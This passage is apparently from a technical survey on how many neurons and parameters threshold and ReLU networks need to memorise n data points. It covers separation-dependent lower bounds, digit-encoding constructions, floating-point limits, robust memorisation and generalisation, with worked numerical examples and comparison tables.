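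Along each axis there are 20 neighbouring pairs with opposite labels. A first-layer neuron can separate at most one pair per axis, and only if its weight on that coordinate is nonzero. So the first layer needs at least 20 nonzero weights per coordinate and 20d in total, or about 2d/delta in general. One neuron can separate a pair on every axis, since a hyperplane can cross all the axes, but this reduces only the number of neurons, not the number of nonzero weights. The bound counts every nonzero weight, even if they are all equal, so it is not a bound on the number of independently adjustable parameters.

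The table compares these results, leaving out logarithms and constant factors, including those in the exponent. The lower bounds for separated data assume that the dataset size n is at least the number of points used in the argument.

| Result | Points | Neurons | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: Baum | general position | n/d | n + d |
| Sufficient: Huang and Huang | distinct | n | nd |
| Sufficient: Vershynin | delta-separated, on the sphere | e^(1/delta²) + √n | e^(1/delta²) · (d + √n) + n |
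| Sufficient: Rajput and colleagues | delta-separated | 1/delta + √n | d/delta + n |
| Necessary: counting labelings | any | √n, if d is at most √n | n |
| Necessary: alternating labels on a curve | general position | n/d in the first layer | – |
| Necessary: clusters | delta-separated | 1/√delta in the first layer | – |
| Necessary: alternating labels on a circle | delta-separated | 1/delta in the first layer | – |
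| Necessary: alternating labels on the axes | delta-separated | – | d/delta |

The √n entry for counting labelings follows from the weight bound, because k neurons arranged in layers have at most k²/4 connections among themselves and kd to the input. The lower bounds then match the construction of Rajput and colleagues in both columns, up to logarithmic factors. In the weight count, the n term comes from the labels and the d/delta term comes from the geometry, which matters here only because the neurons use threshold activations.

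### What the logarithms hide

The logarithms are large at realistic sizes. For a million points in ten dimensions and delta = 0.1, the counting bound requires about 420 neurons and 49,000 weights. The construction has about 140,000 neurons and 41 million weights, even if the codes are evenly spread. It has a seventh as many neurons as Huang and Huang's single layer but about four times as many weights.

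In low dimensions, the first layer doesn't need to grow with log n. The grid from the discussion of retrieval structures, with cells of side delta/√d, puts each data point in its own cell, and each grid wall is a threshold neuron with a single weight. In ten dimensions with delta = 0.1, this takes 63 walls per coordinate, or 630 neurons with 630 weights, while the random layer for points in the ball needs 1,680 neurons and 16,800 weights. The grid's neurons never have to change, whatever the number of points. However, their number grows like 2d · √d/delta, so for a million points, random hyperplanes need fewer neurons in 20 or more dimensions.

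The lower bound of π/delta also has room for improvement, at least when the points fill the ball. In d dimensions, m hyperplanes create at most

R(m) = (m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose d)

regions, and the output is constant on each. If the hyperplanes were fixed, the network could realise at most 2^R(m) labelings. They can move when the labels change, but by Cover's count, m neurons can divide n points in at most (en/(d + 1))^((d + 1)m) ways. All 2^n labelings are therefore possible only if

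n ≤ R(m) + m · (d + 1) · log2(en/(d + 1)).

In ten dimensions, the ball holds at least 10^10 points that are at least 0.1 apart, so this inequality requires 49 first-layer neurons instead of 31. For a full ball in higher dimensions, the requirement grows at least like d/(e · delta), while random hyperplanes need on the order of (d/delta) · log(1/delta) neurons. A first layer of order 1/delta therefore can't be enough for every dataset, and the two bounds for a full ball still differ by a factor of log(1/delta). For smaller datasets, the gap of order log n remains. In the later layers, the gap is between n/log n and n · log² n weights.

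### When the labels follow the geometry

All these lower bounds rely on the worst labels for a given set of points. In a real task, such as telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, the labels do not alternate along a circle, so the bounds may not indicate how large a network the task needs. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2023) address this objection in *Memorization With Neural Nets* by fixing both the points and their labels before choosing the size of the network.

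Their algorithm draws random hyperplanes until each pair of points with opposite labels is separated by at least one of them, in the required direction. Two points with the same label may lie on the same side of every hyperplane. To build the second layer, the algorithm picks a point from the smaller class and adds a neuron that counts the hyperplanes separating an input from this point. The neuron fires if this count is lower than it is for every point of the other class. With many hyperplanes, the count is roughly proportional to distance, so the neuron fires inside a ball around the chosen point that reaches to the nearest point of the other class. The algorithm repeats this for uncovered points of the smaller class until none is left, and the output neuron combines the balls.

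The size of the network depends on how many balls it takes to cover each class. Their radii must be somewhat smaller than the distance to the other class, so regions far from the boundary need only a few large balls. If K1 balls cover the smaller class and K2 the other, the second layer has at most K1 neurons, and the first layer has on the order of

(1/delta) · log(K1 · K2) + ω

neurons for data in the unit ball. Here delta is the distance between the centres of balls from opposite classes, and ω measures how large and complex the parts inside the balls are. For data in a k-dimensional subspace, ω is at most of order k/delta. The number of points does not appear, and a network of this size exists even for infinitely many points.

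This is consistent with the lower bounds, because the size now depends on the labels. For alternating labels on a circle, each ball covers only one point, and the advantage disappears. In the worst case the second layer grows linearly with n, making the network larger than Rajput and colleagues' network. Dirksen and colleagues also use alternating groups of points on a line to prove that their algorithm cannot avoid this.

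Their experiments support the theory most clearly on artificial data. On Two Moons, a dataset of two interleaved half circles in the plane, the required width stopped growing at around 800,000 samples. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. When the network had to tell ones from nines, the width of its second layer levelled off as the number of images grew, but for ones and eights it grew almost linearly. For most other pairs of digits, the width did not level off completely. For CIFAR-10, the second layer was very large relative to the number of images. Dirksen and colleagues suggest that the datasets may be too small to show the effect, that noise may make the classes overlap, or that balls may be the wrong shape for image data.

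The first layer doesn't need many neurons on MNIST. The smallest angle between two images is around 0.17, so by the calculation for points on a sphere, about 390 random hyperplanes through the origin give all 70,000 images different codes. For the Two Moons sample of 1,000 points, the smallest angle is about 0.0000024, and the same formula gives 17 million hyperplanes. Adding biases avoids this problem because the points are much better separated in distance than in angle.

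Covering classes with balls can also miss a simple solution. Dirksen and colleagues give an example in which the two classes lie on parallel lines that are closer to each other than neighbouring points on the same line. A single threshold neuron can separate the classes, but their algorithm gives every point of one class its own second-layer neuron. They point to Lee, Mammadov and Ye (2024), who describe the classes with polytopes, which have flat faces, instead of balls. Their heuristics find small ReLU networks that make few errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but there is no guarantee that the heuristics will succeed or that the networks will be small.

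## ReLU networks that use fewer parameters than data points

A threshold network needs about n weights to memorise n points, up to a logarithmic factor, because each neuron passes on only one bit. A ReLU neuron passes on a number whose digits can hold many labels, so the VC bound for ReLU networks of any depth requires only order √n parameters, or 354 for a million points. Constructions came close to this bound in two steps, in 2020 and 2021.

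### From n to n^(2/3)

About n parameters are always enough. The network of Zhang and colleagues has 2n + d parameters and gives each point its own bias and output weight, even if the point's label is a single bit.

Park and colleagues first project the points onto a line, scaled so that each point has a different integer part, which we call its position. A table with a label for each of V possible positions takes only about √V parameters, because the digit-reading networks of Bartlett and colleagues pack many entries into each weight. But the projection spreads the points over a range larger than n², which makes √V larger than n, so the network must compress the range before using the table.

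The network reduces the range of positions by folding. Suppose the positions lie below 2T. One layer leaves those below T in place and shifts the others by some number b, wrapping around at T. A point from the lower half and a point from the upper half collide for only one value of b. There are at most n²/4 such pairs, so if T is greater than n²/4, some b avoids all collisions. Each fold halves the range and takes only a few parameters. Once T is n²/4 or less, a single shift may not work, and folding the range down to V takes on the order of n²/V neurons. Reading the table takes about √V parameters. The two counts are equal at V = n^(4/3), where both are about n^(2/3).

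Park and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters suffice to memorise a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4.5 million suffice for the 15.8 million labelled boxes in Open Images, which has 600 classes. They also prove that a sufficiently deep network only three neurons wide can memorise n data points with order n^(2/3) parameters.

### Writing the dataset into the weights

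For n = 1 million points, a table with n^(4/3) entries has 100 million entries, 99% of them empty. Vardi and colleagues replaced the table with a list that has one entry per point, giving its position and label. The range of positions then has little effect on the size of the list, because doubling the range adds only one binary digit to each entry.

Their network works in three stages:

1. A single neuron projects the points onto a line. A random direction shrinks the distance between two given points by a factor of more than about n² · √d with a probability of only order 1/n². There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so some direction keeps all of them apart. After scaling, the projected points are at least 2 apart and lie between 0 and R = 10 · n² · √(πd)/delta.
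2. The points are now in order along the line, and the construction cuts this sequence into blocks. For each block it joins the binary positions of the points into one long number u and their labels into another number w. Both numbers are weights of the network. For each input, the network finds the right block and fetches its u and w.
3. The remaining layers read u digit by digit, compare each position with that of the input, and output the label from w that belongs to the matching position.

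Building this network does not require a long search. For a close variant, Yu, Gao and colleagues show in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024) that a random direction works with probability one half, so a few attempts are usually enough. Their variant requires separation only between points with different labels.

### Four points in two blocks

The corners of the square, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1), make a small example with the labeling 1010, which a single threshold neuron cannot realise. The neuron 3·x1 + x2 + 4 sends C to 1, D to 3, B to 5 and A to 7. Three binary digits are enough for each position, and two blocks of two points give the following strings:

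| Block | Points | Positions | u | Labels | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | 001, 011 | 001011 | 1, 0 | 10 |
| 2 | B, A | 101, 111 | 101111 | 0, 1 | 01 |

As ordinary numbers, the two values of u are 11 and 47, and the two values of w are 2 and 1. A few ReLU neurons compute a function that is 1 on an interval [a, b] and 0 more than half a unit outside it:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(2a − 2x)) + ReLU(1 − ReLU(2x − 2b)) − 1.

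The network uses this function with the interval from 1 to 4 for the first block and from 5 to 8 for the second. It multiplies each block's function value by that block's u and w, then adds the results over the blocks. Input A is at position 7, where the function is 0 for the first block and 1 for the second, so the sums are the second block's u and w, 101111 and 01.

To read the digits, the network uses a triangle function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

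φ(z) = ReLU(ReLU(2z) − ReLU(4z − 2)),

which is 2z up to z = 1/2 and 2 − 2z from there to 1. A number between 0 and 1 has 1 as its first binary digit if it lies in the falling half. Applying φ again gives a function with two triangles, which falls exactly where the second digit is 1, and so on. The network detects whether the function is falling by following two copies of the number that start slightly apart. If the copy that started lower is now higher, the digit is 1.

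For the string 10 in the first block, the copies start at 2/4 + 1/16 = 0.5625 and 2/4 + 1/8 = 0.625. Applying φ once gives 0.875 and 0.75. The order has reversed, so the first digit is 1. Applying φ again gives 0.25 and 0.5, which are in the original order, so the second digit is 0. The gap between the copies doubles at each step, so subtracting the second copy from the first and multiplying by a known power of two gives 1 if the order is reversed and −1 if it is not. The final ReLU turns the −1 into 0.

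For the input A, the first three digits of u are 101, or 5, which does not match 7. The next three are 111, or 7, which matches, so the network outputs the second digit of w, which is 1. For any other labeling of the square, only the two values of w change. For example, the labeling 0101 needs the values 01 and 10.

This network has about 34 layers, while three threshold neurons with nine parameters could memorise the same points. The method saves parameters only when there are many points.

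### Why the size grows like √n

The same layers read the numbers for every block. With m blocks, the network needs about 3m layers to fetch the right numbers. Reading takes about three layers per digit, or 3 · (n/m) · log2 R layers for the n/m positions in a block. Using more blocks therefore adds fetching layers but reduces the number of reading layers. The two layer counts are equal at m = √(n · log2 R), which is the number of blocks that *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* uses for networks of constant width.

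Each layer has at most 12 neurons, so the number of parameters is proportional to the depth, apart from the d weights of the projection. When d is fixed and 1/delta is at most polynomial in n, log R is of order log n, and the parameter count is of order √(n · log n). This is within a factor of √(log n) of the VC bound. If the number of classes grows like a fixed power of n, the lower bound also contains this factor, so the construction is optimal up to a constant.

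However, the constants are large. For a million points in ten dimensions with delta = 0.1, R is about 5.6 · 10^14, so a position has 49 binary digits. The best choice is 7,000 blocks of 143 points, which leads to about 42,000 layers. With roughly ten nonzero weights per layer, the network has some 400,000 parameters, less than half of n but over a thousand times the 354 that the VC bound requires. Vardi and colleagues count only nonzero weights. If zeros counted too, as they do in ordinary software, 42,000 full layers of 12 neurons would have more than six million parameters. The number of nonzero weights per point falls as the dataset grows. For 100 million points, the same estimate gives 4.5 million nonzero weights.

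### How the labels fit into so few weights

Any model that memorises a million points with two labels needs at least a million bits. The network has enough because its weights are very long. In the example, each u has 143 · 49 = 7,007 binary digits and each w has 143. The 7,000 blocks together hold 50 million bits, of which 49 million describe positions and one million are the labels. For n points, the total is n bits for the labels plus n · log2 R for the positions.

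Such long weights are unavoidable, since the bit bound implies that √n parameters need about √n bits each. Even longer weights would not allow fewer parameters, because the VC bound of order √n holds at any precision.

The weights of Vardi and colleagues' network encode the projected position of every training point. Their method needs to store these positions, but the retrieval structures described earlier do not.

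The positions are not necessary. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) constructs a threshold network of depth 14 that memorises n binary vectors using only weights of 0 or 1. If n1 of the points have label 1, the network has about log2 (n choose n1) weights, plus lower-order terms and a term polynomial in d. This is at most about n one-bit weights, close to the minimum for any model. The network has many more parameters than that of Vardi and colleagues, but stores fewer bits in total.

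### Less depth or shorter weights

Vardi and colleagues also show how to limit the depth. For any L up to √n, they divide the points into n/L² groups of L² points, build a network for each group and place the networks side by side. Each network outputs 0 at the points of all other groups, so the outputs can be added. The combined network has depth about L and about n/L parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The VC bound for networks with L layers has the same form.

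The logarithms and constants matter here too at realistic sizes. Dividing the example's million points into 25 groups reduces the depth from 42,000 to about 8,400 layers but raises the number of parameters to two million. The network of Zhang and colleagues has one hidden layer and needs no more than two million parameters.

Placing the networks for the groups one after another instead allows shorter weights. With groups of B² points, each weight has about B bits and the whole network has about n/B parameters. The product of these is about n, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the bit bound.

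Trained networks also seem to benefit from depth, though far less. Park and colleagues compared image networks with about 50,000 parameters each on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The deeper and narrower networks reached higher training accuracy on both. Test accuracy rose with depth on SVHN but fell on CIFAR-10. Very narrow networks failed to memorise the training set. Three neurons per layer are enough in theory, so training did not find the parameters that the theorem guarantees. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training can find a memoriser with far fewer parameters than points.

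### Floating-point arithmetic

The triangle function doubles any rounding error each time the network applies it. Reading the last of 7,007 digits therefore requires arithmetic with more than 7,000 digits throughout. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, which is enough for one 49-digit position but not for two. Each block of the example could then contain only one point, and the saving in parameters would disappear.

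Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, point out that results proved for exact arithmetic do not automatically hold on computers. For a tiny number t, the expression (1/t) · (1 + t − 1) equals 1, but a computer rounds 1 + t to 1 and returns 0. Their constructions account for rounding in every operation. In standard formats, including 32-bit numbers and the 16-bit bfloat16 format common in machine learning, order n parameters are enough to memorise n points with threshold networks and, under a mild condition on the inputs, with ReLU networks. Order n parameters are also necessary, because each parameter has a fixed number of bits.

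Fixed-precision number formats can still reduce the parameter count by a constant factor. The 4.5 million parameters for Open Images would have to store 15.8 million · log2 600, or about 146 million bits. This is about 32 bits per parameter, so 32-bit weights would have almost no bits left after storing the labels.

The objection that these networks are artificial is therefore correct for existing hardware. The theorem still rules out any lower bound above about √n parameters for ReLU networks memorising n moderately separated points, unless the bound also assumes limits on precision, depth or the training method.

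### What the network does at new points

The network of Vardi and colleagues outputs 0 unless an input's position is close to a stored one. In the example, it stores a million positions out of more than 10^14 possible ones. If new points are spread evenly through the ball, fewer than one in ten million is close enough to trigger a stored label. The network therefore labels practically every new point 0, and if the two classes are equally common, it is right about half the time.

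A network that memorises a training point may still give a different label if the point shifts slightly. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study networks that must give the correct label everywhere in a ball around each training point. They measure the radius as a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between points with different labels. Order √n parameters are still enough, up to logarithmic factors, if ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), which is about 6 · 10^(−8) for the million points in ten dimensions. The number of parameters in their constructions grows to order n at ρ = 1/(5√d) and to order n · d² as ρ approaches 1. They also prove that some datasets need at least ρ² · min(n − 1, d) neurons in the first layer, so a single projection is not enough for large balls in high dimensions.

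For distributions in which points of different classes are at least a fixed distance apart, Yu and colleagues prove two negative results about accuracy on new data.

- If the distribution also has bounded density, then for every sample of n points some memoriser with about √n parameters has an accuracy of at most 51%. The proof modifies the second stage of Vardi and colleagues' construction so that as many unseen points as possible fetch the wrong label.
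- For any fixed width, there is a distribution in some higher dimension on which every memoriser of that width has an accuracy of at most 51%, however large the sample.

The theorems of Yu and colleagues are narrower than their conclusion that the existing minimal constructions do not generalise. The result on √n parameters shows that some memoriser of that size generalises poorly, not that all do. The result on width covers all narrow networks, but only for a specially chosen distribution.

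They also show that memorisation does not always require on the order of √n parameters. If the labels come from a fixed distribution with separated classes, a constant number of parameters, N, is enough for samples of any size, because a single network can represent the boundary between the classes. This does not contradict the lower bounds, which concern arbitrary labels. In this setting, memorisation needs N² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to guarantee good accuracy on new data, and that many are enough if the memorising network has at most N parameters. But no efficient algorithm can always find such a small network unless P = NP. Yu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that generalises with enough data, but its networks may have on the order of n² · d parameters. On CIFAR-10, these networks have lower test accuracy than networks trained in the usual way.

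### Fewest bits and random choices

A network with few parameters can still generalise badly because each parameter may hold thousands of digits. Harel and colleagues obtain a guarantee by minimising the number of one-bit weights. They assume that a small network generates the labels of binary vectors and that noise then flips a fraction ε of the labels. They choose a network with the fewest weights among all threshold networks of a fixed depth that fit the noisy sample. If the flips are independent of the points, the chosen network's error rate on equally noisy new data approaches 2ε(1 − ε) as n grows. With 10% of the labels flipped, that is 18%, compared with 10% for the best possible predictor. They note that the constructions with fewer parameters than points would not give a useful guarantee of this kind, because their total number of bits grows faster than n.

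Bad memorisers may also be rare among all networks that fit the data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, choose a ReLU network of width W and depth D at random from all those that fit the sample, with every weight in a fixed interval. If a smaller network of width w and depth d' computes the labels, the random network's error rate is at most of order w · d' · W · D/n, up to logarithms and factors for the input and output dimensions. For W = 100, D = 10, w = 10, d' = 3 and a million points, this expression is 0.03. The corresponding ratio for the VC dimension of the full architecture is about 1, so it gives no useful bound on the error rate.

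This is because the small network can be extended to the larger architecture in a vast number of ways, which together fill far more of the parameter space than the networks that fit the sample but generalise badly. A bad memoriser can take up very little of that space. In Vardi and colleagues' construction, for example, thousands of weights must be correct to thousands of digits.

The guarantee weakens if some labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang's proof then adds to the small network a memorising component that produces a narrow spike at each mislabelled point. For deep networks, the resulting bound on the error rate is about W times the fraction of wrong labels, so with W = 100 it is useful only if that fraction is well below 1%.

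## How the size of a ReLU network depends on separation

About √n parameters are enough for a ReLU network to memorise moderately separated points. However, the network's depth grows with the number of digits in each projected position, and so with log(1/delta), while the VC bound of order √n does not depend on delta. Either very close points require more parameters, or the construction uses more than it needs. Counting the labelings of one fixed set of points cannot show which is true, because the distances between the points do not affect the count. Siegel's theorem (*Journal of Approximation Theory*, 2026) gives a bound that does depend on delta, by counting over many sets of points at once.

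### Opposite labels on a fine grid

The proof uses T points spaced delta apart on a diameter of the unit ball, so T is about 2/delta. These points are split into T/2 pairs of neighbours. Each dataset consists of n/2 of the pairs, with the left point of each pair labeled 0 and the right point labeled 1. The datasets differ only in which pairs they contain, so there are (T/2 choose n/2) of them.

For any setting of its parameters, a network labels every grid point, including those that a dataset ignores. It fits a dataset only if its label rises from 0 to 1 inside each chosen pair. If the label rises in at most M pairs, the network fits at most (M choose n/2) datasets. As its parameters vary, it must therefore be able to produce at least

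(T/2 choose n/2) / (M choose n/2) ≥ (T/(4M))^(n/2)

different labelings of the grid, provided that T is at least 2n.

For example, suppose each dataset has ten points on a grid of 1,000, and M = 20. There are about 2.6 · 10^11 ways to choose five of the 500 pairs, and one labeling of the grid fits at most 15,504 of these choices. The network must therefore be able to produce at least 16 million labelings, which takes 24 bits. Counting the labelings of a single set of ten points gives only 1,024, or ten bits.

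The limit on M is essential. A model that labels the whole grid alternately 0 and 1 fits all of these datasets at once, and a general decoder can do this. Separation therefore adds only a double logarithm to the number of bits that any model needs.

ReLU networks can also alternate often, but their size limits how often. Along a line, a network of width W and depth L computes a piecewise linear function with at most (W + 1)^L pieces. No piece contains two rises, because the function has to fall between them. So log M is at most of order P, the number of parameters.

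Warren's bound on the signs of polynomials limits the number of labelings of the grid to (A · T)^P, where log A is also at most of order P. Comparing the logarithms of the two counts gives

(n/2) · (log T − log 4M) ≤ P · (log T + log A).

Each pair contributes about log T to the left side, which is the information in its location, and each parameter contributes about log T to the right side. On a very fine grid, log T outweighs the other terms, and P must be at least about n/2. To find out how fine the grid has to be, Siegel supposes that P is below n/6. Then log 4M and log A are at most of order n, so for some constant c both are at most half of log T whenever delta is below e^(−cn). The inequality becomes

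(n/4) · log T ≤ (3P/2) · log T,

which implies P ≥ n/6 and contradicts the assumption. Below this separation, at least n/6 parameters are therefore necessary, even with two classes. Since order n parameters always suffice, this is the correct order.

Unlike Sontag's theorem, Siegel's sets a minimum distance between the points, though it is extremely small. Working out the constants for ReLU networks gives c ≈ 0.12 for large n. For a million points, delta would have to be below about 10^(−50,000). Writing down one coordinate to that accuracy takes about 167,000 binary digits.

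Irregular gaps between the points make them hard to memorise. A deep network can produce a huge number of regularly spaced rises with few parameters, but it has to store information to put n/2 of them in arbitrary places. Closeness alone does not cause this difficulty. If n points are evenly spaced, a first-layer weight can stretch them to any convenient spacing, and *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* cites a construction with W²·L² of order n for two classes, whatever the distance between neighbours.

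### Trading width for depth

Siegel's theorem covers only exponentially small separations. In the width-and-depth paper, Xin Yang and Yunfei Yang derive bounds for every delta and for C classes. The bounds given here are from their November 2026 revision and differ from those in the first version, from March.

Their network has the same three stages as that of Vardi and colleagues. More width helps it fetch the two long numbers for the input's block and read their digits. A network of width W and depth L can represent a function with on the order of W²·L linear pieces, so it can fetch the numbers for that many blocks. It can also read about log W digits per layer, because reading m digits at once takes on the order of 2^m neurons.

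The trade-off follows from these two facts. With W²·L blocks, each block contains n/(W²·L) points, and for fixed d each point takes on the order of log(1/delta) + log C digits. Reading a block therefore takes about

L ≈ n · (log(1/delta) + log C) / (W² · L · log W)

layers, which rearranges to

W² · L² · log W ≈ n · (log(1/delta) + log C).

For a million points in ten dimensions with delta = 0.1 and two classes, the exact formulas allow networks such as these:

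| Width | Depth | Parameters, counting zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 21,685 | 11 million |
| 50 | 5,149 | 13 million |
| 170 | 937 | 27 million |
| 689 | 157 | 74 million |

Wider networks are far shallower but have more parameters. All four have more parameters than Zhang and colleagues' network with one hidden layer, which has two million. With the same d and delta, and counting parameters that are zero, the design with width 22 has fewer parameters than Zhang and colleagues' network only above about 36 million points.

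For a network that memorises every delta-separated dataset, Yang and Yang prove that W²·L, which is the order of the number of parameters, must be at least a constant times

min(n, log(1/delta) + √(n · log C)).

The proof is simplest for constant width and two classes. The numbers of parameters and neurons are then both of order L, so log 4M and log A in Siegel's inequality are at most of order L. If L is much smaller than log(1/delta), these terms are small compared with log T, and the inequality implies that L is at least of order n. Otherwise, L is at least of order log(1/delta). The √n term comes from counting the labelings of a single set. For more classes, Yang and Yang let the left point of each pair take any label from the lower half of the classes and the right point any label from the upper half, so the count also involves log C.

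They also prove that W²·L² is at least of order n · log C/(log n + log C). If 1/delta and C both grow like fixed powers of n, this bound is of order n. The construction reaches that order when its width also grows like a power of n, so its trade-off between width and depth is then optimal. For two classes, the bound and the construction differ by a factor of log n.

### Between √n and n

The bounds are further apart when the separation is between polynomially and exponentially small. Suppose log(1/delta) = n^a for some a between 0 and 1, with constant width, two classes and fixed d. Because the width is constant, the number of parameters is proportional to the depth. The lower bound on the number of parameters is of order max(n^a, n^(1/2)), while the construction uses order n^((1+a)/2). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

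| a | delta for a million points | Lower bound | Construction | Ratio for a million points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | n^(1/2) | n^(1/2) | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2 · 10^(−14) | n^(1/2) | n^(5/8) | 6 |
| 1/2 | 10^(−434) | n^(1/2) | n^(3/4) | 32 |
| 3/4 | 10^(−13,700) | n^(3/4) | n^(7/8) | 6 |
| 1 | 10^(−434,000) | n | n | 1 |

The row for a = 0 covers all separations that are polynomially small in n, because n points fit in a fixed dimension only if log(1/delta) grows at least like log n. The bounds match at both ends of the range of a and differ most at a = 1/2, by a factor of n^(1/4).

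The construction loses parameters because its weights contain every position in full, which takes about log(1/delta) digits per point. Using the folds of Park and colleagues to shrink the range of positions to about n²/4 first avoids this and closes the gap up to logarithms. Each fold takes one layer with a few neurons. (ReLU neurons cannot produce the jumps in the folding function exactly, but shifting all the points slightly beforehand keeps them away from the jumps.) After about log2(1/delta) folds, each position has only about 2 · log2 n digits, and the network can store the shortened positions instead. The total depth is then of order

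log(1/delta) + √(n · log n),

which exceeds the lower bound by at most a factor of order √(log n), for every a up to 1.

For a million points in ten dimensions with delta = 10^(−434), Yang and Yang's formula gives about 116,000 layers at width 22. If the network folds the data first, the folding takes 1,451 layers, and storing and reading the shortened positions takes about 20,000 more. At constant width, the separation therefore adds a number of parameters of order log(1/delta), which matters only once it exceeds the roughly √n parameters that the labels require at any separation.

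### Correct labels in a whole ball

Robust memorisation requires the network to give the right label throughout a ball around each data point, as in the work of Kim and colleagues described earlier. Their ratio ρ is the ball's radius, scaled so that ρ = 1 when the closest balls with different labels touch.

*Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) constructs a network for every ρ below 1. It measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, so the balls are cubes. For each data point, the network computes a function that equals the point's label on its own cube and is zero or negative on every cube of another class. The output is the largest of these functions. The network is 3d + 1 neurons wide and 2n + 1 layers deep. It has (n − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 nonzero parameters, or about 125 million for a million points in ten dimensions. As ρ approaches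 1, the functions have to fall more steeply between neighbouring cubes, and some weights grow without limit.

Every hidden layer of this network passes on all d input coordinates. Yu and colleagues prove that a width below d fails for some dataset and some radius. If the first layer has fewer than d neurons, the input can move in some direction without changing any neuron's output. In a suitable dataset, such a movement leads from one cube to another with a different label. This argument uses linear algebra rather than counting labelings.

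Smaller balls allow narrower networks. Using ordinary distance, Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, show that a width of k neurons is enough if

ρ ≤ n^(−2/(k−6)) / (4 · √(e · d)),

for k between 7 and d + 5. For k below d, they also show that some dataset defeats every network of width k if ρ is above 4832 · n^(−2/k). With a fixed width, the balls must therefore shrink as n grows. If d is fixed or grows in proportion to the width, and ρ is a small enough constant, a width of order log n is both necessary and sufficient, as long as it stays below d.

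The upper bound is useful at realistic sizes. For a million points in 1,000 dimensions and ρ = 0.0002, it gives a width of 15. The lower bound is much weaker because of its large constant. For a million points, it rules out only widths of three or less, even when the balls nearly touch.

Egosi and colleagues prove the lower bound with two concentric spheres in k + 1 dimensions. Points of one class lie on the inner sphere, close enough together that the balls around them cover it. Points of the other class cover the outer sphere more coarsely, with gaps about as large as the inner sphere's radius. For any direction, some line in that direction then passes through both an outer point and the ball around an inner point. The output of a first layer with k neurons stays constant along at least one direction in k + 1 dimensions, so the network gives the same output at two places where the labels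 differ.

The exponent −2/k comes from the number of points needed to cover the spheres. Let s be the distance between the spheres and r the radius of the balls. If the inner sphere has radius √(r · s), each covering needs on the order of (s/r)^(k/2) points. Setting this equal to n gives r/s of order n^(−2/k). The proof counts the points in a covering, with the labeling fixed.

### The number of parameters as the balls grow

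Kim and colleagues also use a single labeling to prove a lower bound on the width of the first layer. The origin gets one label, and the d points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes get the other. The balls around these points then have radius ρ/2. If the first layer has m neurons, there is a subspace of dimension at least d − m along which moving the input doesn't change the output. The squared distances of the d axis points from this subspace add up to at most m, so at least one point is within √(m/d) of it. If that distance were below ρ, the network would give the same output at two points in balls with different labels. Hence m must be at least ρ²·d, and each of these neurons has d weights. For d = 1,000 and ρ = 1/2, the first layer needs at least 250 neurons.

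Their other lower bound does come from counting labelings. Let k be 1/(1 − ρ²), rounded down, and suppose that k is at most d. Given any labeling of the first k axis points, place the centre of the label-1 ball at the point whose first k coordinates are +1 for label 1 and −1 for label 0, with the rest zero. Place the centre of the label-0 ball at the negative of that point. The centres are 2√k apart, so each ball has radius ρ√k. By the choice of k, this radius is at least √(k − 1), which is the distance from each axis point to the centre with the same label. By continuity, a network that is correct in both balls is correct at all k axis points.

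In the VC bound, two robustly memorised points thus count as k ordinary ones, so n points count as k·n/2. This gives a lower bound of order √(n/(1 − ρ²)) parameters. For a million points in ten dimensions with ρ = 0.949, k is 10, so the network must be able to realise all labelings of five million points. The depth-independent VC bound then rises from 354 to 791 parameters.

The upper bounds rely on different constructions for small, medium and large balls. For small balls, Kim and colleagues project the data to about log n dimensions and lay a grid so that each ball fits inside one cell. The network assigns each cell a number and memorises the label for each number, using about √n parameters. Medium balls cannot all avoid the grid walls at once, so the construction splits the points into groups and shifts the grid differently for each. With g groups of n/g points, the total is g · √(n/g)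 = √(g·n) parameters, and g grows to about n · √d · ρ. In this range, the network may give wrong labels in an arbitrarily small part of a ball, because ReLU neurons cannot change the cell number abruptly at a wall. Adding threshold neurons would remove this error. For large balls, the projection has to keep about ρ²·d dimensions.

The table shows the resulting bounds, omitting constants, logarithms and the d weights that connect a first neuron to the input. The bounds are on the total number of weights, including those equal to zero.

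| ρ | Sufficient | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | √n |
| up to 1/(5√d) | n · d^(1/4) · √ρ, with a small error | √n |
| larger, up to √(1 − 1/d) | n · d² · ρ⁴ | ρ² · d · min(n, d) + √(n/(1 − ρ²)) |
| above √(1 − 1/d) | n · d² | d · min(n, d) + √(n · d) |

For large balls, the upper bound can be much larger than the lower bound. With a million points, d = 1,000 and ρ = 1/2, the formulas give a lower bound of about 250,000 and an upper bound of about 6 · 10^10. Counting only nonzero weights makes a large difference here, since Yu and colleagues' network for cubes has on the order of n·d of them. Kim and colleagues report, in the conference version of their paper, bounds that match up to logarithms for every ρ if d is at least comparable to n.

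The √n in the first row cannot hold for every separation. Kim and colleagues state it for all datasets of distinct points, with an architecture that depends only on n, d, C and ρ. But a network that memorises a dataset robustly also memorises it in the ordinary sense, so by Siegel's theorem it needs at least n/6 parameters when delta is below e^(−cn). The architecture must therefore also depend on the ratio of the separation to the diameter of the dataset.

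## Transformers and convolutional networks: proved and measured capacity

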